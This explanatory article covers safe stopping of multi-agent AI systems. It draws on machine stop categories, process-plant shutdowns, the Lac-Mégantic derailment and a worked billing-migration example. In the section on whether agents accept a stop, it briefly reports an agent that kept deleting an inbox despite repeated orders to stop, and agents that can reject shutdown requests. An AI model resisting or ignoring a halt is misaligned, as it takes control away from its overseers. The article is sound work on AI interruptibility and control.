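# Designing safe stopping for multi-agent AI systems interrupted mid-task

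## What is left unfinished when a group of agents is stopped

An AI agent is an AI model together with the program that lets it use tools over many steps with little human involvement. Companies now run agents in groups, and sometimes people have to stop a group partway through a job because they notice an error, the budget runs out, or the agents start doing something nobody asked for. Safe stopping aims to end the group's work without leaving the half-finished part corrupted or dangerous. Engineers who build machines, railways and databases faced versions of this problem long before AI agents did, and some of their methods apply to agents.

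### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

The model inside an agent only produces text. The harness, which is ordinary software, does everything else. It runs the model in a loop, carries out its requests and holds its credentials. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request that the harness turns into an action, such as running a command, writing to a database or making a payment. After a tool call, the harness adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with a message and no tool call, and by then it may have made hundreds of calls.

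Bolin points out that an agent's output includes more than its message, because tool calls change the environment. A coding agent's main product, for example, is usually the code it has edited. Cutting the model off mid-sentence therefore stops little besides the text. Edits remain in the files, payments already sent remain sent, and outside systems keep processing the requests they have received.

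Definitions of "harness" vary a little. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment, where the harness is the instructions and guardrails around the model. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, applies the word to all the running software between the model's output and its external effects, including whatever tracks state between model calls. Liu's wider sense is more useful for thinking about stopping, since that software needs a record of what was in progress when the stop came.

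Groups of agents often have a hierarchy, in which an orchestrator splits up a job and hands the parts to sub-agents. Anthropic built its research product this way, with a lead agent that delegates to specialised sub-agents working in parallel. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Multiagent orchestration*, lists audits and migrations among the jobs that suit many agents at once. Agents in the same session share a workspace, a file system and a set of credentials, but each has its own conversation history. One agent can therefore depend on files that another is halfway through changing, and have no record of the change.

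### A billing migration, halted partway

A company might use four agents to move 10,000 customers from an old billing system to a new one, with each agent going through the customers in the same order. One copies customer records into the new system, another cancels the old payment schedules, a third creates the new schedules, and the last emails customers about the change. When someone stops the group, the copying agent has dealt with 6,000 customers, the cancelling agent with 5,500, the creating agent with 5,000 and the emailing agent with 4,800.

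Since all four follow the same order, these counts sort the customers into five blocks.

| Position in the order | Customers | Old schedule | New schedule | Email | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4,800 | 4,800 | gone | active | yes | move complete |
| 4,801 to 5,000 | 200 | gone | active | no | moved but not told |
| 5,001 to 5,500 | 500 | gone | none | no | no payment schedule |
| 5,501 to 6,000 | 500 | active | none | no | harmless extra copy |
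| 6,001 to 10,000 | 4,000 | active | none | no | untouched |

This is a partial state, the condition of the affected systems when a job has started but not finished. Most of it is tolerable. The extra copies do no harm as long as the old system keeps billing those customers, and the 200 customers who never got an email may be confused by their next statement. The serious problem is that neither system will collect money from the 500 customers who have no payment schedule.

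No single agent's progress figure would reveal these 500 customers. The cancelling agent is 55 per cent done and the creating agent 50 per cent, and neither figure looks wrong on its own. The gap appears only when somebody subtracts one count from the other. The problem also grows while the agents are stopped, as more of these customers reach the date on which they should have paid. A stopped system is therefore not necessarily in a safe state, meaning one in which it can remain without causing unacceptable harm.

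### What else is in flight

The counts include only finished steps. When the agents are stopped, other work is still in progress, and some of it is hard to see.

If a model is interrupted while generating a response, the harness can discard the text, which has no effect until the harness acts on it. Stopping is harder when the response contains several tool calls and the harness has already carried out some of them. The conversation record then contains requests without results. *Orchestral AI* (2026) presents an agent-building framework that repairs mismatched tool results at the start of each run. It also checks an interrupt flag while working through tool calls, so that a user can halt a long computation without corrupting the state of the conversation. These measures protect the agent's own record, but not outside systems such as a billing database.

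An unanswered tool call is harder. Suppose the creating agent's harness has asked the new billing system to set up a schedule for customer 5,001, and the stop comes before the reply. The schedule may or may not exist, so either 499 or 500 customers are without one. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. Its *Cancellation* (2026) sets out the rules for withdrawing a request. The program that sent the request sends a cancellation, in some set-ups by closing the connection. The server should then stop work, free its resources and send no response. But the cancellation can arrive after the work is complete, and the server may ignore it if the request cannot be cancelled. The sender should ignore any response that arrives later.

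These rules keep the traffic orderly, but they can leave the harness with no evidence about customer 5,001. The harness receives no answer if the server abandoned the work, and it disregards the answer if the server finished. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to programs such as code editors, has a related rule that agents should ignore late answers and not use them to resume cancelled work. This is sensible because a late answer that restarted the agent would defeat the stop. Still, a harness could record a late answer without acting on it, and whoever has to work out what happened to customer 5,001 would want that record.

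Sometimes work also continues after it is cancelled. For tools written in Ruby, the Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* guide describes cancellation as cooperative, meaning that long-running tools check for a cancellation signal and exit early if they find one. The library does not forcibly end their code, so a tool without the check would presumably run to the end. If the harness later repeats a request without having received the result of the first attempt, customer 5,001 could get two schedules and pay twice. Liu warns that interrupting a step partway through and then retrying it can silently corrupt data.

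Some work also continues without any agent. A mail service that has accepted a batch of messages will send them even if the agent that submitted them has stopped, and a job that an agent has scheduled for midnight will still start then. In the billing example, the 5,000 new payment schedules are scheduled jobs, so the new system will charge those customers on the due dates even with all four agents switched off. The company wants these charges to go ahead, and an order to halt everything would block them. Whoever designs the stop therefore has to decide which later effects to allow.

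Sub-agents can outlast the agent that started them. In Anthropic's orchestration system, an agent can write a program that runs many other agents in the background, and those agents continue after the first one has ended its turn. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes background sessions that keep running with no terminal attached, so closing the window does not end them. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents the company's experimental agent teams. When every agent listed in the on-screen panel is idle, the agents disappear from it after 30 seconds. They are still running and can receive messages, so an empty panel does not mean that every agent has stopped.

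Agents may also hold locks when they are stopped. A lock gives one agent sole use of a resource until the agent releases it. *AnovaX* (2026) describes a voice assistant that runs up to eight child agents at a time. A child agent must hold the keyboard and mouse lock to type, which prevents two from typing at once. A monitoring routine checks every half second for agents that have exceeded their time limit and marks them as killed. Any design of this kind has to handle the lock when the agent holding it is stopped. If nothing releases the lock, every other agent that needs the resource waits, but if the software releases it immediately, the next agent may start with a command half-typed or a record half-written.

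Open sessions and credentials pose a similar problem. An access token generally stays valid until it expires or someone revokes it, so a stray process that still has the token can use it after the agents have halted. But where agents share credentials, as they do in Anthropic's orchestration system, revoking the token also cuts off any agent that could have repaired the damage.

Finally, stopping the agents does not undo the messages people have already received or anything they have done in response. In the billing example, 4,800 customers have an email announcing the move, and some will have acted on it, perhaps by updating their card details or cancelling a payment at their bank. The company can send a correction, but that gives customers another message to read and perhaps misunderstand.

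### Three questions inside the phrase "kill switch"

Public debate about stopping AI systems in 2026 has mostly used the phrase "kill switch". *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 briefing for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, applies the phrase to mechanisms that rapidly shut down processes believed to be contributing to a harmful event. These mechanisms can act on chips, data centres, networks or software, with narrow or broad effects. A bipartisan bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. According to Hall's *Scientific American* article, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, the bill was still in committee in September 2026.

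Safe stopping raises three separate questions: whether anyone can halt the system, whether it will comply, and what state the halt leaves things in.

Whether anyone can halt the system depends on who controls the hardware, the network and the harness. Halting it can be simple if one company runs the servers. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that a local cutoff switch is "probably technically trivial", but he thought a global one was almost impossible.

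Whether agents accept a stop matters when the stop reaches the model as an instruction or when the agents can work around it. In Anthropic's agent teams, the lead agent sends a shutdown request, which the receiving agent can approve, or reject with an explanation. Liu mentions an agent that kept deleting a security researcher's inbox despite repeated orders to stop, and *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tests whether agents issue further commands after being halted mid-task. Corrigibility, an AI system's property of accepting correction and shutdown without working against them, mainly concerns whether agents accept a stop.

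Even with good answers to both of these questions, the work may be left in a bad state. If the billing company cuts power to its servers, the halt succeeds completely, but 500 customers have no payment schedule. The result is the same if all four agents obey and stop immediately. The company would be better off if the creating agent carried on for another minute to finish those customers, but to an outside observer that might look much like stalling.

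The policy discussion only touches on the work a halted system leaves unfinished. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader interventions can cause more collateral damage. They suggest that anyone issuing a shutdown order ask where the incident comes from, which mechanism would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism and how to verify that it worked. None of these questions covers unfinished work. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School comes closer in Hall's article, describing a kill switch as a set of actions that can "stop, isolate, and safely degrade" a system. Machine-safety engineers have long used stop categories to make a related distinction between cutting the power at once and bringing a machine to rest under control.

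After meeting in Singapore in May 2026, an international group of researchers, companies and government bodies set out ten principles for managing agents in a consensus document. One is interruptibility, which means that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. The document also makes whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs responsible for halting the agent and, where necessary, reverting its effects.

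The four verbs would have different effects in the billing migration. Pausing or stopping all four agents leaves 500 customers without a schedule. Redirecting could mean letting the creating agent finish customers 5,001 to 5,500 while the other three remain paused, so that every customer has a schedule. Reversing could mean restoring the 500 old schedules, if the old system still has their details, but it cannot retrieve the 4,800 emails. "At any point" is therefore a demanding requirement, because what operators can reverse depends on what the agents have already done.

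Liu proposes a more modest practical test. A system passes if, after someone stops an agent in the middle of a job, it still has a record of which steps are done, repeats no destructive step, and waits for fresh permission before continuing. Liu separately recommends making actions reversible where possible. The test needs that addition because a system could record every step correctly, repeat nothing and wait for permission, and so pass, while the 500 customers in the billing example still had no way to pay their bills.

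## How machines are stopped, and what carries over to agents

Engineers classify machine stops by what happens to the power. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. In category 0, the control system immediately cuts power to the drives, so they cannot control how the machine comes to rest. In category 1, the drives stay powered until they have brought the machine to rest, then lose power. In category 2, the drives bring the machine to rest in the same controlled way but stay powered afterwards.

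### One machine for each category

An industrial robot arm makes a category 0 stop when it exceeds a safety limit or when the safety-related part of its control system develops a fault, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path. A smoother stop would depend on the controller, which may have failed.

A cold mill, which rolls metal sheet under high tension, needs a category 1 stop. If the power went off at once, the sheet would stay under tension and could snap. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* (2024) explains that the mill instead lowers the tension along a set ramp before the power goes off. Category 2 suits a machine whose hydraulic oil has to keep circulating while the machine is stopped.

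Modern motor drives have built-in safety functions for these stops. Safe Torque Off prevents the drive from supplying energy that could turn the motor. The motor then coasts unless something brakes it, so a suspended load also needs a mechanical brake. Safe Stop 1 slows the motor to a standstill and then applies Safe Torque Off. Safe Stop 2 also slows the motor to a standstill, but then holds it in position under power while the drive checks that it does not move.

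These functions roughly match categories 0, 1 and 2. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* pairs Safe Torque Off with category 0 and the timed form of Safe Stop 1 with category 1. Manufacturers' labels vary, though. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes the company's category 2 stops as either Safe Stop 1 or Safe Stop 2.

In the timed form of Safe Stop 1, the drive begins braking and starts a timer. When the timer runs out, the drive applies Safe Torque Off whether or not the motor has stopped, so a category 1 stop that overruns turns into a category 0 stop. ABB's IRC5 robot controller gives its motors about one second to stop the robot before it removes their power, according to the product manual excerpted in ManualsLib's *1.1.3 Protective stop and emergency stop*. Because the timer does not check the braking, a motor that fails to slow down will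 run until the time is up. Designers have to allow for this when they decide how far away people must stay.

### Rules for choosing and overriding a stop

The category depends on a risk assessment of the machine. Kollmorgen's *Stop and Emergency Stop Function* (2013), a drive maker's summary of the rules, says that stopping takes priority over starting and that category 0 takes priority over category 1. An operator can therefore cut the power to a machine that is already braking gently.

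An emergency stop has stricter rules, some of them in a separate standard, ISO 13850. One person must be able to trigger it by hand at any time, without consulting instructions. It may use only category 0 or category 1, presumably because a machine that keeps its power could move again. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI systems, quotes ISO 13850 as saying that the emergency stop "shall override all other functions". Releasing the button must not restart the machine. A similar question for a group of agents is who may restart it.

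ISO 13850 also bars designers from using an emergency stop in place of other safeguards. The button is a backup for guards, sensors and speed limits, whereas people in public debates about AI often treat the kill switch as the main protection.

### A robot that falls when the power goes off

Category 0 works well when a machine without power is harmless, but a walking robot without power falls over. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Siemens with a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that carried small cubes between two workstations. A light curtain, which detects anyone crossing a plane of light beams, guarded the open side of the work area. If someone crossed it or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller wirelessly commanded the robot to stand still and keep its balance.

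The robot cannot always freeze at once. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to put that foot down first, and stopping too abruptly can make it fall. It also needs power and a working balance program to stay standing, whereas an ordinary machine remains safe with its power off.

Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response time at about 1.1 seconds, most of it the robot's movement. They also cut the communication link in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot came to a stable standing halt in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This shows that the method can work, but 12 trials are too few to estimate reliably how often it would fail.

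Engineers can estimate that rate for a conventional emergency stop. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens design in which two heavy-duty switches cut the power. The switches have an estimated dangerous failure rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one failure in 79,000 years of operation. No such figure exists for the part of the humanoid system that stops the robot.

Ding and colleagues describe the halt as "tentatively resembling Stop Category 1" because they have not verified how the robot stops internally or whether its power eventually goes off. If the power stays on to keep the robot upright, category 2 seems to fit better, which the rules do not accept for an emergency stop. They also note that interrupting the robot while it is handling an object may leave that object in an indeterminate condition. A robot can therefore be standing safely with its job only partly done.

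*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) applies the stop categories to robots under AI control. It considers a robot moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. Withdrawing the robot's authority halfway could injure the patient, so the proposed protocol has the robot slow down, bring the patient to a supported position and ask a qualified person to take over. If nobody took over in time, the robot would make a category 1 or category 2 stop. A collision or excessive force could still require category 0, whatever the robot was doing. Eide and Holt have not tested the protocol, and they leave the time limits for each step to whoever deploys the robot.

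### The same categories for agents

An agent depends on a running process and on credentials that other systems accept, much as a machine depends on its power supply. Killing only the process leaves valid credentials that any stray copy can use, while an agent that loses only its credentials may keep retrying or look for another way to get access.

By this comparison, a category 0 stop kills every agent's process and revokes its credentials at once. A category 1 stop gives the agents a deadline to wind down, then does the same. A category 2 stop pauses the agents but keeps their context (the record of the work so far) and their access.

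The numbering is an inference from the machine definitions, but published sources support parts of it. Perez applies the distinction between an immediate cut and an orderly shutdown to AI agents in general terms. Perez also separates hard stops, which revoke a system's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which reduce its permissions or access to tools. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* lists revoking access tokens and other credentials, which corresponds to category 0, among the functions of a kill switch.

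The closest software parallels to categories 1 and 2 come from a vendor describing its own product. In Restate's *a remote control for your agents*, an agent that receives a cancel signal stops generating text and can save partial work or clean up before it exits. A pause halts the work so that someone can fix a problem and then resume it. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) likewise proposes separate "suspended" and "terminated" states, and notes that termination is difficult when an agent has outstanding tool calls or has passed its access on to others.

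In the billing migration, a category 0 stop leaves 500 customers without a payment schedule, because no agent still has the access to create one.

A category 1 stop can close the gap. The copying, cancelling and emailing agents stop at once, while the creating agent carries on from customer 5,001 to 5,500. At 10 schedules a second, it finishes in 50 seconds, and the harness then revokes its credentials. Every customer now has a schedule, but 700 of those who have moved have not received the email. The cancelling agent has to stop first because, if it kept working at the same speed as the creating agent, the gap would move down the list without shrinking.

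If a category 2 stop immediately pauses all four agents, the gap stays open until somebody allows the creating agent to continue, which could then close it in 50 seconds. While the gap is open, about 17 of the 500 customers will miss a payment each day, if the due dates are spread evenly over a 30-day month.

A machine in a category 2 stop comes to rest under control and then holds its position, so pausing agents instantly matches it only loosely. A closer match would let the creating agent finish the 500 schedules and then pause the group without removing its access. Categories 1 and 2 would then differ only in whether the agents keep their access afterwards.

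The timed form also carries over. Suppose the company sets a deadline of 60 seconds, which would normally leave the creating agent 10 seconds to spare. If the new billing system accepts only 5 schedules a second, the agent will have created 300 when the time runs out. The harness still revokes its credentials, leaving 200 customers without a schedule.

| Type of stop | Customers with no schedule after 60 seconds | Agents' access after 60 seconds |
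|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | 500 | revoked |
| Category 1, at 10 schedules a second | 0 | revoked |
| Category 1, at 5 schedules a second | 200 | revoked |
| Category 2, immediate pause | 500 | kept |
| Category 2, gap closed before the pause | 0 | kept |

A longer deadline would help when the billing system is slow, but it would also give a faulty agent more time to do damage. If the company stopped the group because the creating agent was entering the wrong amounts, 500 more customers would get a wrong schedule during the 50-second wind-down. Category 0 might then be the better choice, and almost certainly would be if the agents were sending customer data to a stranger. As with machines, the choice depends on whether another minute of work is likely to do more harm than an abrupt halt.

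The priority rules suggest some requirements for agents too. An operator should be able to cut a wind-down short at any time, and no orchestrator or instruction in a prompt should override an emergency stop. A pause button that leaves credentials valid should not serve as the emergency stop. The deadline also needs a timer that the agents cannot change. Perez similarly argues that an agent should not be able to decide whether a valid stop command applies to it, or disable the mechanism that enforces the command.

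### Where the analogy breaks down

A motor exerts no torque once its power is cut, but a payment can still go through after the agent that sent it has been shut down and its credentials revoked. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a business that pauses an agent after the agent's request for a $200 hotel payment gets no reply. The payment may already have gone through or may still go through, as with the new schedule for customer 5,001.

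Nandi and colleagues therefore ask separately whether any further payment can happen and which payments did happen. Their design puts a trusted payment service between the agents and the provider. The service records each payment before authorising it. When a stop comes, the service accepts no new payments and waits until each recorded one has either completed or permanently lost its authority. They give a computer-checked proof that no further payment can then occur. To know which payments went through, the service also needs a truthful report from the provider on each one.

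The proof assumes that every payment goes through the service. A second set of credentials that bypassed the service would break the guarantee, and the service's records would not show payments made with those credentials. In the billing example, revoking the creating agent's credentials does not answer either question about customer 5,001.

Some machines also have this problem. Nandi and colleagues point out that a robot or spacecraft may carry out queued commands after its controller has halted. An agent is most like a motor when it acts directly on something the harness controls, and least like one when another organisation's system carries out the action.

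Agents also lack a single power supply. Companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many of them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) concludes, "There's no single plug to pull." Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agentic system, from the model and its connections to tools down to the processors and the electricity supply. Different companies often control these places, and a halt at one can leave work running at another. Cutting the electricity may also destroy the logs of what happened.

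A command to stop is also less dependable in software than in a drive with certified safety functions. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) interrupted a self-designed harness during a 30-second command. In all three runs, the harness immediately reported the command as "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and took effect. This was a small test of one harness, but an operator who believed the message would have wrongly thought the command had not finished.

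A stop does different things in different common agent frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls built into several of them. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received messages continue after a stop and finish the current message. CrewAI has no stop or cancel command, only limits on time and the number of steps. An operator who triggers what looks like a category 0 stop may therefore find that the agents keep running for an unknown time, like a coasting motor.

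Agents differ most from machines during the wind-down. In a category 1 stop, a robot arm keeps to its programmed path and a cold mill lowers the tension along its set ramp, so the remaining power is used only to stop the machine. An agent winding itself down chooses its own next steps and can use its remaining access for anything that access permits. The creating agent needs 50 seconds to add 500 schedules, but with its full credentials it could also alter the 5,000 it has already made.

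Perez's soft stop suggests a partial remedy of reducing an agent's permissions before the wind-down begins. The creating agent could keep only the right to add one schedule each for customers 5,001 to 5,500, and the other three agents could lose their access immediately. The creating agent could still enter a wrong amount for those 500 customers, so the company must either trust it with those entries or give the wind-down to something else.

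## Choosing the condition in which to leave the system

Whoever winds down a system needs to know what condition to leave it in, and the law gives little help. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button, or something similar, that brings them to a halt "in a safe state", but as Perez points out, the Act does not define that state. Engineers who design safety equipment for factories do have a definition, and it changes where to look for a safe state.

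### What counts as a safe state

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that keep equipment safe. A draft of its definitions, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), defines a safe state as the state of the equipment under control "when safety is achieved", and safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Instrumentation Tools' *What is Safe state* reports that IEC 61511, the standard for chemical plants and refineries, has almost the same definition, with "process" in place of "equipment".

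The draft treats the equipment as separate from whatever controls it and defines the safe state as a state of the equipment, so the definition is less circular than it sounds. In the billing migration, the agents are the controller, and the equipment is the two billing systems, including the customers' payment schedules. If 500 customers have no schedule, the state is unsafe even when all four agents are idle, and it may be safe at other times while all four are working. Someone still has to decide which risks are unacceptable.

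A note in the draft adds that equipment may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before the final one, and that some safe states require continued control, perhaps indefinitely. An electric saw is safe with its power off, but the humanoid robot at Siemens stays upright only while its balance program runs. Similarly, stopping a group of agents that drafts reports leaves some drafts unfinished, whereas stopping a group that keeps a hospital's booking system running takes away a service that people need.

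### Shutting down a process plant in order

Process plants show why the route to a safe state matters. Suppose a reactor contains chemicals that give off heat as they react, and pumps circulate water to cool it. If an operator cuts all the power at once, the pumps stop but the reaction continues. The rising temperature speeds up the reaction, and the pressure may climb until the vessel releases its contents, which the shutdown was meant to prevent. It is safer to stop the supply of chemicals first, keep cooling the reactor until the reaction dies down, and turn off the pumps last.

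Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown and finds the idea in American workplace law. A court that orders people out of a dangerous plant must exempt anyone needed to shut it down "in a safe and orderly manner".

A plant's safety instrumented system can start the sequence without an operator. It consists of sensors, a logic unit and shutdown valves, and it brings the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement such as pressure crosses a set limit. If it fails, relief valves and physical containment provide further protection. According to the abstract of IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the current IEC 61511 standard, the system's job is to "achieve or maintain" a safe state.

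Engineers usually build these systems so that losing power or signal triggers the shutdown. Kenexis, an engineering consultancy, describes a valve that power or air pressure holds in its running position against a spring. When that power or pressure is lost, the spring moves the valve to its safe position. A broken cable then has the same effect as a deliberate command, so the shutdown doesn't depend on a message getting through during an emergency.

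This is common practice, but the standard doesn't require it, and it doesn't suit every hazard. Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety* notes that some safety actions need power. If the protection works by pumping in a chemical to slow a reaction, a power cut disables it.

Perez recounts two incidents that show the strengths and limits of this arrangement. In 2017, investigators found malware built to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered it only because the malware had accidentally sent the controllers into their failed-safe state, which shut the plant down. At DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas in 2014, operators mistakenly attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar drainage problem, and a toxic release killed four workers.

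For agents, the nearest equivalent is permission to act that expires unless somebody renews it. This works only if the agents leave the system in a safe condition when their permission expires, which they would not do in the billing migration.

The IEC has been cautious about the term "fail safe". Its 1997 draft avoids the term, on the grounds that it suits fairly simple equipment whose ways of failing are well understood. The 2010 edition of the same definitions allows designers to apply the idea if they also meet the standard's other requirements. Agents are complex, and nobody has a full list of the ways they fail, so a designer has to show that switching them off is safe in each case.

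### The train that stopped above Lac-Mégantic

At about 10:50 p.m. on 5 July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil stopped for the night at Nantes, Quebec. The engineer, the only crew member, parked it on a slope about seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* describes what happened next.

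The engineer set hand brakes on the five locomotives and two other cars, then shut down every locomotive except the first. Hand brakes are mechanical and need no power, but the locomotives' air brakes, which were also on, relied on a compressor driven by the one running engine. Railway rules required the hand brakes to hold the train by themselves, and required a test to prove it. The engineer did the test with the air brakes still on, so the train stayed put and the hand brakes appeared sufficient.

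The lead locomotive was smoking heavily. The engineer and a traffic controller agreed to deal with it in the morning, and the engineer left for a hotel. Shortly afterwards the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off the electrical breakers in the cab, as railway instructions directed. They discussed the train's condition with a second controller and a track foreman sent by the railway, who had no background in operating locomotives. Everyone then left without starting another engine.

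The engine had stopped just before midnight. Air leaked slowly out of the brakes, and about an hour later the train began to roll. It reached 65 mph and derailed near the centre of Lac-Mégantic at about 1:15 a.m. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* includes estimates of the braking force at each stage, based on tests of the locomotives. Holding the train on that slope took about 146,700 pounds of force.

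| Situation | Hand brakes (lb) | Locomotive air brakes (lb) | Total (lb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, engine running | 48,600 | 215,500 | 264,100 |
| About an hour after the engine stopped | 48,600 | 97,400 | 146,000 |
| Hand brakes alone, as the rules required | 48,600 | 0 | 48,600 |

While the engine ran, the train had far more braking force than it needed, but its safety depended on that faulty engine. The hand brakes supplied only a third of the necessary force. The Board concluded that 17 to 26 hand brakes would have held the train without the air brakes. The railway's minimum for a train of that length was nine, so meeting the minimum would not have been enough without a proper test. In a re-enactment, shutting down four locomotives and setting seven hand brakes took 9 minutes 20 seconds. Setting 18 hand brakes instead, which might have held the train, took eight minutes longer.

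Two automatic protections also failed to apply the brakes. The brakes on the cars apply themselves when air pressure falls quickly, but the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Investigation findings in the July 2013 rail accident in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec* (2014) lists among the causes a leak of about one pound per square inch per minute, too slow to trigger them. The lead locomotive also had a device that applies the brakes if the engineer stops responding. Cutting the power to such a device usually applies the brakes too, much like the spring in a plant's shutdown valve. Somebody had wired this one directly to the battery, so it still had power after the firefighters switched off the breakers. Cutting the power failed to apply the brakes on five of the eight locomotives the Board examined, and no rule required it to do so.

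The locomotives later failed in the same way on a small scale. They had broken away in the derailment and come to rest on an uphill slope beyond the town. About an hour and a half after that, the last of their air was gone, and the front section rolled back towards the centre and hit the section behind it.

A halted system, including a paused group of agents, stays in a safe state only while whatever supports it keeps working. A category 2 stop, which leaves the agents with their access, is little use on Monday if the creating agent's credentials expire on Sunday. In the halted billing migration, 4,500 customers still have an active schedule in the old system. If a technician, following instructions as the firefighters did, switches that system off on the date set in the original project plan, all 4,500 will lose their schedules. Anyone stopping the agents therefore needs a list of what has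 to stay on, how long it will last and who is responsible for it.

### Minimal risk and the Cruise accident

A driverless car has to choose where to stop as well as how. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Eide and Holt read the standard as requiring the choice to account for both the risk of stopping and the risk of carrying on. A car that brakes to a halt in a fast lane may be hit by the next car, so pulling over is often better. Similarly, according to Perez, when a passenger pulls the alarm between stations on some trains, the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely.

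On 2 October 2023, a Cruise driverless taxi in San Francisco pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. A human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked, but it hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over. The taxi drove on for about 20 feet, dragging her and seriously injuring her. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless taxis later that month.

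The car had already stopped, and it did further harm by moving to a place that is normally safer. The software had misclassified the crash as one in which that move would have been reasonable. A wind-down can go wrong in the same way if the company planned it for a budget limit but the agents are being stopped because they are entering wrong amounts. When the cause of a stop is unclear, there is a good case for holding the system still until a person has looked, provided that it can stay in its present state that long.

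### The graded steps of ARC-2

Eide and Holt's ARC-2 protocol, published in November 2026, sets out a route to a safe state for robots under AI control. It starts when monitoring shows that a robot has moved far enough from its certified behaviour to justify narrowing what it may do. The protocol has six steps:

1. The robot switches to a fallback mode. It loses its full authorisation but may still operate within narrower limits.
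2. It reduces its speed and autonomy to the minimum needed to reach a safe intermediate state.
3. It continues the current action only as far as that state, for example by setting down a load at the nearest safe point.
4. It asks a qualified person to take over, and reports its condition, what triggered the transition and what the handover requires.
5. If nobody takes over within the time limit, it makes a category 1 or category 2 stop.
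6. A collision, excessive force or a sudden move outside its approved conditions may require a category 0 stop, whatever the robot is doing.

The robot's authority shrinks before it stops moving, as in Perez's soft stop. The handover request is also useful, because a person who doesn't know why the robot stopped could easily choose the wrong next action. Whoever authorises the robot must decide beforehand who is qualified to take over and what happens if nobody comes.

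The proposal comes from a company that develops governance tools for autonomous systems. Eide and Holt acknowledge that false monitoring signals could force a dangerous stop. They also leave open whether withdrawing a robot's authority is itself a safety function that needs a formal reliability rating. The third step presents a further difficulty because it assumes that the robot can reach a safe intermediate state. If the robot has already started something that it can neither finish nor set down, the protocol can only move on to a handover or a stop. Planning has to prevent that situation before any stop command arrives.

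### Planning so that a stop remains possible

The planning requirement can be written as a condition. Let *s* be the state of all affected systems, including any requests still in progress, and let *T* be the longest time a stop may take.

**Stoppable state:** *s* is stoppable if a known stopping procedure leads from *s* to a safe state within time *T*, without new permissions.

A multi-agent system should plan to take a step only if every state the step could lead to is stoppable, or if an authorised person has approved the step as a point of no return.

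If a job starts in a stoppable state and every step obeys the rule, the job remains stoppable until it reaches an approved exception. *T* has to allow for a stop that arrives during a step, such as when the humanoid robot has one foot in the air. It should also be shorter than the time it takes for the unfinished state to start doing harm. If the billing system takes payments at midnight, a wind-down that ends at 12:05 a.m. is too late. A state should count as safe only if it can last until someone is available to deal with it.

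The procedure has to be known in advance because it is hard to devise a good one during a stop. For about an hour at Nantes, somebody could have started another locomotive or set more hand brakes, but nobody at the scene recognised the need. The rule excludes new permissions because a stop usually involves removing permissions, and the person who could grant more may be asleep.

Irreversible steps can still satisfy the condition. Nobody can unsend an email, but emailing a customer whose move is complete leaves that customer in a safe state. Cancelling a customer's old payment schedule may be easy to reverse, but the customer has no schedule until somebody restores it. A planner that checked only whether a step could be undone would misjudge both cases.

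In the original billing job, the condition limits how far the cancelling agent may get ahead of the creating agent. If the creating agent adds *r* schedules a second, it can close a gap of at most *r* × *T* customers in time. If *T* is 60 seconds, the limit is 600 customers at 10 schedules a second and 300 at 5 a second. The creating agent can therefore close the gap of 500 in time at the faster speed but not at the slower one. A careful planner would use the slowest speed it expects, here 5 schedules a second, and pause the cancelling agent when it gets 300 customers ahead.

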